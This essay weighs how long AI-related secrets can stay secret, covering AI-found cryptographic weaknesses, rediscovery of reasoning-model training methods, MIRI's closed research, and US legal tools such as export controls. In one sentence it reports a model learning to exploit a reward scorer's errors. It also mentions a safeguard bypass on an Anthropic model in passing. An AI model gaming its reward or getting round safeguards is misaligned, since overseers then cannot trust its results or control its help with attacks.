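Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, calls responsible disclosure "essential" when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to respond (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.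 The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without that interest make similar arguments.

The joint statement cites her to argue that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is probably true of a capable adversary given enough time, but a pause could still help. American intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the companies' work. An adversary cannot steal a finding that nobody has made, so a pause could delay one that is better at stealing research than at doing it.

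Which risk matters more depends mainly on how far behind adversaries are. If they are a few months behind, a pause would leave defenders ignorant of a weakness that others are about to find. If they are several years behind, the companies may be creating what an adversary wants to steal. Outsiders lack the evidence to tell which is true, and the government may lack it too. Limiting the research to small, well-guarded teams is a sensible compromise, because it lets defenders keep learning and gives spies fewer targets.

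Withholding the details hinders other researchers. The review group asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are useful evidence when choosing what to adopt next. The companies have said that the new standards do not share the weaknesses they found, but independent cryptographers cannot check this without the details. The unexplained design of DES aroused suspicion for the same reason.

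### What two discoveries imply

Two companies reached similar findings within months of each other, which suggests that a third could soon do the same. In the survival model, this would mean a high rate of rediscovery, so preventing leaks would not keep the findings secret for much longer.

But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the companies wrote that they had each found "weaknesses", which may not be the same ones. If they found different weaknesses, the public still has no example of anyone rediscovering a particular secret, although there may be many more weaknesses to find. The companies are also withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the time between the discoveries. That may be deliberate, since a rival could infer from a short gap that the search was likely to succeed quickly.

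The two searches were also not fully independent, even if neither company saw the other's results, because both train their models on much of the same published mathematics. Anthropic had also publicly reported in its July paper that a model could do this kind of research for about $100,000, which may have encouraged others to try. On 24 November both companies released proofs of the same long-standing conjecture in theoretical computer science, that two classes of calculation known as VP and VNP are different. Again, the shared date is weaker evidence than it seems, because one company may have hurried to publish after learning that the other was about to.

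The estimate matters most for adversaries, who may not have comparable models. Few groups can currently run a model as capable as the unreleased ones that found the weaknesses. That number will rise as other developers catch up, and it could rise suddenly if the companies sell access to equally capable models. A customer could then use one to find the same weakness without stealing a file or hiring an employee. This is presumably why both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, though those safeguards do not apply to a foreign developer's own model.

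### What the warning gave away

The fission physicists of 1940 tried to keep their withholding secret. The NSA could not do the same and also persuade thousands of organisations to replace their encryption quickly. Adversaries learned from its warning that AI had found real weaknesses in systems people use, which gave them a good reason to spend more on looking for those weaknesses.

The official advice also narrowed the search. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, so urging people to adopt them suggests that the problem is in those methods and not in an ordinary cipher such as AES. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The announcement is a poor clue for an adversary. Security experts had already warned that quantum computers could threaten elliptic curves, so the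 companies would have had to leave P-256 eventually.

The NSA could have given away less by citing only quantum computers, as it had for years. But organisations had been responding slowly to that threat, and there is little reason to think another warning about it would have hurried them. By 2 December, rumours had also made it hard to hide that something had been discovered. The NSA's warning probably gave away little that was still secret, and it gave defenders more reliable information than they were getting from social media.

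A more precise warning would have been possible. In spring 2026 Google found a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption with fewer resources. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how Google's researchers published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a result exists without revealing how it works. A similar proof might let OpenAI and Anthropic show sceptics what they can break while keeping their methods secret, but every rival would also learn which system to attack.

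## Whether conceptual AI progress can be kept confidential

A company can probably keep a good training idea secret for some months, and perhaps for a year or two if rivals need a very large computer to test it. This estimate is rough because it relies on one well-documented case and because outsiders don't know what companies are still hiding.

Training ideas are harder to hide than the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding. The companies can leave those weaknesses unused, but they earn nothing from a training method until they build a model with it, and competitors can then buy access to that model.

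### How an idea gets out

Publication is the route that companies control best. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Google's competitors built their products on it. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

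Staff who change employers take ideas with them. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes high-profile departures from Google DeepMind during a difficult year. A researcher who leaves can help a new employer just by steering colleagues away from experiments that failed at the old one, which the old employer would find almost impossible to prove.

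Copying files leaves traces. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account. But someone stealing a training method might need only a page of notes. Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure.

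Rivals can also study the product. Its price, speed and mistakes give some clues to how it works. More importantly, its existence proves that the problem has a solution.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, copies a skill without necessarily revealing the method behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models, which then reasoned well. A company that did this with a competitor's model could get much of the benefit of a secret method without learning what it was. Distillation can also happen by accident. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages used to train their base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, although they had not set out to include them.

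In practice, rediscovery is hard to separate from the other routes, since a team that works out most of a method alone may still have started because of a rival's product or a remark from a new colleague.

### What companies do about it

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

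Protecting ideas was apparently only part of DeepMind's reason for withholding research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the lab also held back results that made Google's models look weak and results that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing those results might have embarrassed Google or OpenAI without helping anyone build a better model.

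DeepMind's six-month embargo is a small clue to how long it expects an idea to stay valuable. Six months would be too short if managers thought their secrets would last for years, and there would be little reason to wait if they expected rivals to catch up within weeks. But DeepMind also has to recruit scientists who want to publish, so the embargo may be a compromise with its staff.

An embargo does not stop departing staff from taking what they know to a competitor. Business Insider reported the same month that some of DeepMind's British staff had agreed not to work for competitors for up to a year after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff are based, does not enforce most such agreements.

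Companies also limit what their own staff know about each other's work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff developing o1, then known as Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Such restrictions leave fewer people who can leak an idea, but also fewer who might notice a mistake in it.

If an idea gets out anyway, the company can sue under trade-secret law. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, because it contained few allegations about what OpenAI had done. Such suits work best against people who copy documents. A rival who finds the same method independently,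 or works it out by studying the product, has not broken trade-secret law.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, went further than any company. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about misuse, in a field whose researchers routinely posted their papers online for free.

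MIRI, which had no product to protect, was trying to become less confused about how to build AI that people could safely direct. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained that he couldn't predict which of its insights would also make AI more powerful. He said that interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed bounds on the error, makes a calculation more trustworthy but will never speed up an AI system. Probability theory looked just as abstract, yet he considered it central to how people discovered modern machine learning. MIRI should publish its ideas widely if they resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing them might bring dangerous systems closer if they were more like probability theory. Soares thought this uncertainty was a reason to delay publication, potentially for a very long time.

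He also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and they said they brainstormed more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this a real drawback.

Two years later Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The research aimed to find a foundation for safe AI that did not depend on today's machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he said he did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research remained closed by default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes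 MIRI's turn from technical research towards policy and communications, which began in mid-2023.

MIRI seems to have kept its work secret, since no outsider is known to have published the central ideas. But its secrets were unusually easy to keep, because few people were working on the same problems, there was no product to study, and Soares thought the early results would be of little use to ordinary AI researchers. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the unpublished work contained something valuable or only dead ends. Outside criticism might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner, though Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes of failure.

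### o1 and the papers of January 2025

A better test began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's previous model had solved 12% of the problems, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's improvement to reinforcement learning on the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", but gives no formula, reward rule or description of the training data. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary, partly for "competitive advantage". Without the raw text, rivals would find it harder to train their own models on o1's reasoning.

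Even so, a capable team could learn the general technique and what to apply it to from the announcement. The announcement's graphs also showed that results kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer, so a team whose first attempt gave modest results had a reason to continue.

DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published detailed accounts of similar methods in January 2025. DeepSeek's simplest version, R1-Zero, starts with an ordinary language model and repeats five steps:

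1. Give the model a mathematics, coding or logic question, with an instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. Generate 16 responses to the same question.
3. Score each response with fixed rules. It earns a reward for a correct answer, or for code that passes a set of tests, and another for following the format.
4. Compare each score with the average of the 16, and divide the difference by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
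5. Adjust the model so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far it can change at once.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0 (ignoring the format reward), the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a value of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no answer is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The questions therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

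This comparison within a group replaces the second model, often about as large as the first, that older methods trained to predict the reward. R1-Zero was given no examples of good reasoning, but over 10,400 training steps its responses grew longer and it began to check its work and try alternatives. According to the paper's revised text, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Moonshot's report, *Kimi k1.5: Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), describes the same core method. The model generates several responses, is rewarded mostly for correct answers, and learns from how each response compares with the group's average. Moonshot first trained the model on a small set of worked examples, and it also penalised needlessly long responses.

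| | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main source of reward | Not disclosed | Correct answers and format | Correct answers |
| Compares responses with a group average | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples of reasoning first | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 74.4% | 77.9% | 77.5% |

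The companies ran their own tests, so small differences between the scores mean little.

Both Chinese companies released their models and reports on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek probably had a working method earlier, because it released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after the announcement, without explaining how it had trained the model.

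OpenAI had the idea for longer than that. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some of its staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and later reported that Q* had become Strawberry. If Q* already contained the main idea behind o1, OpenAI was ahead of the published papers by at least 14 months. Rivals caught up quickly once o1 was public, which fits the view that knowing a solution exists speeds up rediscovery. The catch-up is weak evidence, though, because rivals may already have been close.

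### What the case cannot settle

Because OpenAI has not published its training method, nobody outside the company can check how closely the other two methods resemble it. The best evidence comes from Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Since he wrote "some", other core ideas may have remained secret.

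Chen could recognise the ideas, but he had little way of knowing how DeepSeek had come by them, since a conversation with a former OpenAI employee, for example, would leave no trace in a paper. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation might have improved the model DeepSeek started from, but it would not explain the training method, because o1's outputs did not contain it.

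There is some evidence of genuine rediscovery. DeepSeek researchers had published the group-comparison technique in early 2024, months before o1 appeared, so they did not need OpenAI's help with the most distinctive part of the mathematics. The idea of rewarding a model for reasoning that leads to correct answers had also been published. But the two Chinese reports are weaker evidence than two independent rediscoveries would be, because both teams had read OpenAI's announcement and much of the same research.

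The case is also famous because the method came out so quickly. Any comparison leaves out ideas that companies have kept secret since 2023, so 130 days is probably shorter than the average time for valuable ideas to come out.

### The gap between open and closed models

People often measure secrecy in AI by how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones closed, so this was roughly a comparison of open and closed models. When Epoch compared open and closed models directly in October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months.

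Neither number measures how long ideas stay secret. A developer may know exactly how a rival trained its model but lack the chips to do the same, so the gap persists even though the idea is no longer secret. A developer may also match a rival's performance through distillation or a different method while the original idea remains secret. The estimates also depend on when companies release their models, since a closed model may have existed internally for months before release.

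The gap is still a useful measure for a government that cares mainly about what rivals can do. If the best open models are only a few months behind, a secret training method gives its owner at most a modest performance lead over them, however well the owner guards it.

### Why some ideas may last longer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding AI ideas in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He argued that the leading companies had largely stopped publishing, so their methods would increasingly differ from those available to everyone else. He thought that keeping these secrets from China might be worth as much to America as ten or a hundred times more computing power. He expected researchers to find the most important ideas within a year or two, and thought the companies' security was so poor that China would steal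 them.

Aschenbrenner argued that even short ideas can be protected. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, many of which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their advantage. The comparison is helpful, but AI companies would find secrecy somewhat harder. A trading firm does not sell its strategy to the public as a product, and it can pay departing employees well to wait a year before starting their next job.

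o1 appeared three months after his essay and fits his description of an important idea quite well. Chinese companies published similar methods just over four months after that. Better security might have prevented a leak, if there was one, but it could not have stopped them from reading OpenAI's announcement.

Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for ideas whose value appears only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the improvements in small experiments and surveyed the literature, but could account for a factor of less than 100. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced increased with model size.

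Someone who tried the transformer only on small models would have underestimated it. If a company found a similar idea today and kept it secret, outsiders might test the same idea, see little benefit and move on. Conversely, Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones, so a team without a large cluster cannot tell which of its promising results will hold at larger scale.

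Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, though his range runs from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is counted. Far fewer organisations have the computing clusters needed to run the largest experiments.

A lead can also depend on many small improvements. If a company has 20 tricks that each make training 5% more efficient, together they make it about 2.7 times more efficient, and losing any one of them hardly matters. In the R1 paper, for example, Guo and colleagues found that one setting, which limits how much the model changes at each step, hurt performance if it was too low and could make training unstable if it was too high. They also avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning tasks because the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's errors. A rival can discover such things, but each discovery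 takes time and computing power.

If a company's advantage consists of 20 small tricks, it is better protected against rivals rediscovering them than against employees leaving. An experienced engineer who leaves may know most of the tricks, and knows which of them work together. Gundlach and colleagues found that a small number of major changes produced most of the measured progress up to 2023, so the small tricks may matter less than people inside the companies think.

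### Cheap experiments and automated researchers

Many useful ideas can be developed with very little computing power. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, examined the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half had required no more than the equivalent of eight H100s, a chip widely used in AI data centres, or about 10²¹ calculations in total. At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s would finish these calculations in about four days. A university department could afford this, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every computer cluster of that size.

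Barnett's sample may understate how much computing power it takes to find new ideas. Both models came from companies that published their methods, and the innovations that closed companies keep secret could have taken more computing power to find. But the result does show that a substantial share of ideas is not protected by having few large clusters in the world.

R1 falls somewhere in between. DeepSeek later reported that the training that turned its base model into R1 cost about $294,000. The base model had cost millions, so the method was cheap to try only for a team that already had a strong model. As more companies release strong open models, more teams can start from one of them.

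AI systems that do research could increase the number of researchers much faster, because a developer can copy a capable system as often as its chips allow, whereas training another human researcher takes years. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research within several years, and perhaps all of it. In the attack on HAWK, a model found in days a weakness that expert reviewers had missed.

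However, a thousand copies of one model would not amount to a thousand independent groups, because they have the same training and may try the same things first. Shared training could also make some secrets harder to keep. If a company's model suggests a new training method, a rival's model that has learned from the same published papers may well suggest it too. An idea from a person with an unusual background might stay secret longer.

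Whether automated research helps rivals rediscover a company's secrets depends on who has it. If only the leading company has capable research systems, it can find new ideas faster while its competitors search at their old speed, and its secrets become no easier to rediscover. If several companies have them, each idea is likely to stay secret for less time, although the company may also find a better idea sooner and so need the secret for less time.

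Computing power could limit the effect. Automated researchers can propose ideas continuously, but those ideas still need testing, and large tests use the same chips that run the researchers. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how severe this bottleneck is, and that studies of automated research have reached conflicting conclusions.

### Two ideas in the survival model

The survival model shows how much these differences could matter. As before, *n* is the number of rival groups, *r* is each group's yearly rate of rediscovery, and *m* is the yearly rate of leaks. All the rates below are assumptions. Sixty groups can test the idea that needs little computing power, and six can test the one that needs a large cluster. Automated research multiplies *r* by five, or by only two where large experiments are the bottleneck.

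| Situation | *n* | *r* | *m* | Half-life | Chance of still being secret after a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap idea | 60 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2.6 months | 4% |
| Cheap idea, automated research | 60 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 17 days | Under 0.1% |
| Large-cluster idea | 6 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.4 years | 61% |
| Large-cluster idea, automated research with a bottleneck | 6 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 10 months | 45% |
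| Large-cluster idea, automated research without a bottleneck | 6 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4.9 months | 18% |

Security matters much more for the large-cluster idea. Doubling the leak rate to 0.4 would cut that idea's half-life from 1.4 years to about one year, but would shorten the cheap idea's half-life by only five days. Large-cluster ideas may also be more likely to leak, because running a large cluster involves many people.

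An idea that takes little compute to use usually stops being an advantage once the first rival obtains it. If the idea requires a large cluster, the rival still has to get the chips, which may take longer than finding the idea did.

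## Legal routes to making AI ideas secret

A company can keep a training method secret through contracts, locked files and trade-secret law. A government that wanted to stop the method from spreading would also need power over people who never agreed to keep it secret. American law gives the US government that power over nuclear information, including any that an AI model produces, but much less power over ideas about AI.

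### Nuclear secrets in AI models

The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for text written by a computer. If a chatbot gives a user a working design for a nuclear weapon, that design is Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson argue that the developer could be liable for communicating it even if the model only combined public sources, because the government won its injunction against *The Progressive* with a similar argument. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

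The weights are a harder case. Zhang and Henderson suggest that they may be born secret from the moment training encodes nuclear information in them, if the public can extract that information. A company that keeps its weights closed can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter is Restricted Data. Filtering is much less useful for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

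This theory requires a distinction between what a model contains and what it could work out. If a model has memorised a leaked design, we can naturally say that its weights contain the design. A model that has only learned physics, and could derive the design after a long calculation, is more like the student before she opens her notebook. Nobody would call her brain Restricted Data because she could derive the design. Zhang and Henderson consider limiting secrecy to the weights responsible for the nuclear information, but researchers usually can't identify which weights hold a particular fact.

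A prosecutor would also have to meet the Act's state-of-mind requirement, for which Judge Warren set a low bar in 1979. AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon help people build nuclear weapons, and Zhang and Henderson point out that the government could use these warnings as evidence. This gives companies a reason to say less about the dangers they find, and perhaps to look for fewer of them.

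Staff without security clearances can't tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is right, because the right answer is secret, and they may not lawfully keep a correct one. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists tested Claude models and gave the company a list of warning signs that its staff could lawfully see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and reported in August 2025 that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The tests used artificial conversations, so they are a limited guide to how well the filter works on real ones.

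Zhang and Henderson think informal arrangements of this kind may suit a few large companies, but that smaller developers need a clear procedure. States may be unable to provide one, because the Act could override state laws on the same nuclear risks.

None of this applies to ideas about AI itself. A better training method doesn't concern any of the Act's nuclear subjects, even if someone later uses it to train a model that can design a bomb. The phrase "all data concerning" weapons is broad, but if it included every tool that a weapons designer might find useful, it would also include general mathematics such as calculus.

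### Secrecy orders on patents

Secrecy orders can cover AI methods too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the Invention Secrecy Act among existing laws that could help contain AI research. It notes that the government has placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography.

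However, a secrecy order binds only people who apply for a patent. A company that relies on trade secrecy files no application for the Patent Office to screen, and academics often publish before they apply. Google holds a patent on dropout, for example, but the inventors posted a paper explaining the method in July 2012, before they applied, so a secrecy order would have come too late.

The route would also become less useful as officials used it more. If they began to issue orders on training methods, companies would stop filing applications for the methods they valued most.

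### Export controls and the order of June 2026

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country, and the company may need a licence. The Department of Commerce could therefore try to control training methods in addition to the chips that run them.

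In June 2026 the department used this power on two AI models. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that Anthropic received an order on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone.

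Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with some cybersecurity tasks. The company said the bypass exposed only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models offered much the same help.

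The order lasted 18 days, ending on 30 June according to Digital Policy Alert. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained it. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

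The order restricted access to models but not to the ideas behind them. A foreign engineer who could no longer use Mythos 5 still knew what she had learned while helping to build it. Anthropic could comply within hours by turning off two products. A similar order about a training method would have been far harder to follow, because the company would have had to keep some of its own researchers away from meetings, code and documents about work they already understood.

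Export rules also largely exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish, so export controls on AI ideas would mostly bind companies that were already keeping those ideas secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, contrast these rules with the Atomic Energy Act, which applies to academic researchers too. If the department removed the exemptions for AI, it would face the same free-speech arguments that Daniel Bernstein made about encryption code.

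### Contracts and a national project

The government can use ordinary classification once it owns or commissions the work. An agency could pay a company to develop training methods and then classify the results. The constitutional problems are smaller, because the researchers agree to the restrictions when they take the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement against a former CIA officer who published a book without the agency's approval.

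In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches people at all mental tasks. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation covered funding and priority for supplies. It did not ask Congress to classify AI ideas, but contracts on that scale would give agencies a legal basis for classifying much of what the companies discovered.

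A contract can't make people forget what they already know. A company joining the programme would bring methods that its former employees had already taken elsewhere, and a rival outside the programme could publish an idea a month after it was classified. The original Manhattan Project had less of this problem because most American physicists who worked on fission had joined secret war projects. An AI version would have to recruit several competing companies and many academics, including foreigners who might not qualify for a security clearance.

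Barnett and Scher consider it an open research question how a national project would bring in other developers and protect its algorithmic secrets. They accept that such a project could limit the spread of AI, but rate its risks of war and of losing control of AI as high. They work for MIRI and favour an international halt, so they had reason to criticise a race.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to secure supplies and gives officials no clear power to stop anyone from publishing. It lets the President give government orders priority over private ones and demand information from companies. President Biden relied on it in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. Mark and Scher think officials might use it to make companies report large training runs. Such reports could help the government learn of discoveries.

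### A new law on the nuclear model

In December 2024, the technology investor Marc Andreessen spoke on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast about meetings he had with Biden administration officials that spring. He said he objected that universities everywhere already taught the mathematics behind AI. According to him, the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret during the Cold War and could do the same to AI mathematics if it decided to. He did not name the officials, and there is no public transcript of the meetings to confirm his account.

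Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, the officials were describing something they might do, not a plan. They also had no power to do it, because the government did not own or control the mathematics. The historical claim was exaggerated too, since the Atomic Energy Commission had lifted its restrictions on mathematics and much of physics by August 1948.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has outlasted that administration. The Russian-language *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe likened the most capable AI models to digital nuclear weapons and supported tighter control over the models.

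Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI ideas secret at creation. Mark and Scher explain that two recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky for an agency to stretch an old law to cover them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

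A new agency would also be slow. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would halve in eight months, so a technical threshold could be badly out of date by the day it took effect. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, but outside scientists would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

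The larger obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher argue that it probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers read and discuss training code, but they don't exchange ideas through weights, which are billions of numbers. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and write that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*. This overstates the ruling, since the panel left that question open, but the distinction between algorithms and weights is plausible. It is also a problem for a government that wants secrecy, because the law could restrict weights, which companies can keep secret anyway, more easily than ideas, which they can't.

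A law that let officials block publication of an algorithm would create a prior restraint, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, doubt that it could. Everyone knew in 1979 what a hydrogen bomb did, but Mark and Scher had seen no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI.

The word "immediate" is also hard to satisfy, because a training method harms nobody by itself. Someone has to obtain the chips, train a model and then misuse it or lose control of it, and the government can try to intervene at each stage. Warren accepted a long chain of events in the *Progressive* case, but he relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act. The government would have a stronger case for keeping a practical method of breaking encryption secret, since an attacker could use it at once.

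Supporters of a new law could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on support for designated terrorist groups that covered even training in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend licensing the release of AI models. The case offers less support for classifying research, because the ban concerned help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently on the same subjects, as a researcher does when posting a paper for anyone to read.

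Academics and developers of open models might sue before AI companies do, because they would have much more to lose from a law against sharing methods with rivals. Most of the companies already hide their best methods, so such a law would suit them quite well.

### Could a researcher know beforehand?

Suppose Congress made secret any "method that cuts training compute tenfold". A researcher would need to know what to compare her method with. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, ordinary progress adds up to a tenfold cut in just over two years. A fixed baseline would therefore soon make almost every modern training recipe secret. With a moving baseline, the same idea might be secret if she had it in January but not in December.

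She would also need to know how the saving changes with scale, since some ideas, like the transformer, help larger models more. Suppose the student, now working on AI, tests an idea on eight H100 chips and finds that it cuts compute threefold. Suppose also that the saving grows by a third each time the experiment becomes ten times larger. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

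| Size of experiment (calculations) | Time on eight H100s | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10²¹ | 4 days | 3.0 times |
| 10²² | 5 weeks | 4.0 times |
| 10²³ | 1 year | 5.3 times |
| 10²⁴ | 10 years | 7.1 times |
| 10²⁵ | 100 years | 9.5 times |
| 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 12.6 times |

If the legal test is based on savings in the largest training runs, her idea was secret from the moment she had it. To find this out, she would need an experiment more than 10,000 times larger than her own, which only a few companies could run. She might post the idea in good faith and not learn that it was secret until one of those companies tried it.

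The definition could also leave out important ideas, and it would be hard to apply to combinations of small ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, so the most important design in modern AI might have fallen outside the definition. Dropout might have too, because it usually slows training and its benefit is a more accurate model. A company could also reach a tenfold saving through 48 improvements of 5% each. Congress would have to decide whether the 48th is secret because of the other 47, or whether only the combination is. Morland's combination of public facts raised the same difficulty in 1979.

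The Atomic Energy Act avoids much of this because it defines secret information by its subject rather than its effect. A physicist knows whether her paper is about producing plutonium, even if she doesn't know whether it is dangerous. The equivalent for AI would be something like "all data concerning the training of general-purpose AI systems". Researchers could apply that definition easily, but it would cover student coursework and thousands of harmless papers.

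A law could instead cover experiments above a certain size, since researchers know an experiment's size before they start. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more computing power than eight H100s. A threshold high enough to exempt university departments would exclude many of the ideas the law was meant to keep secret.

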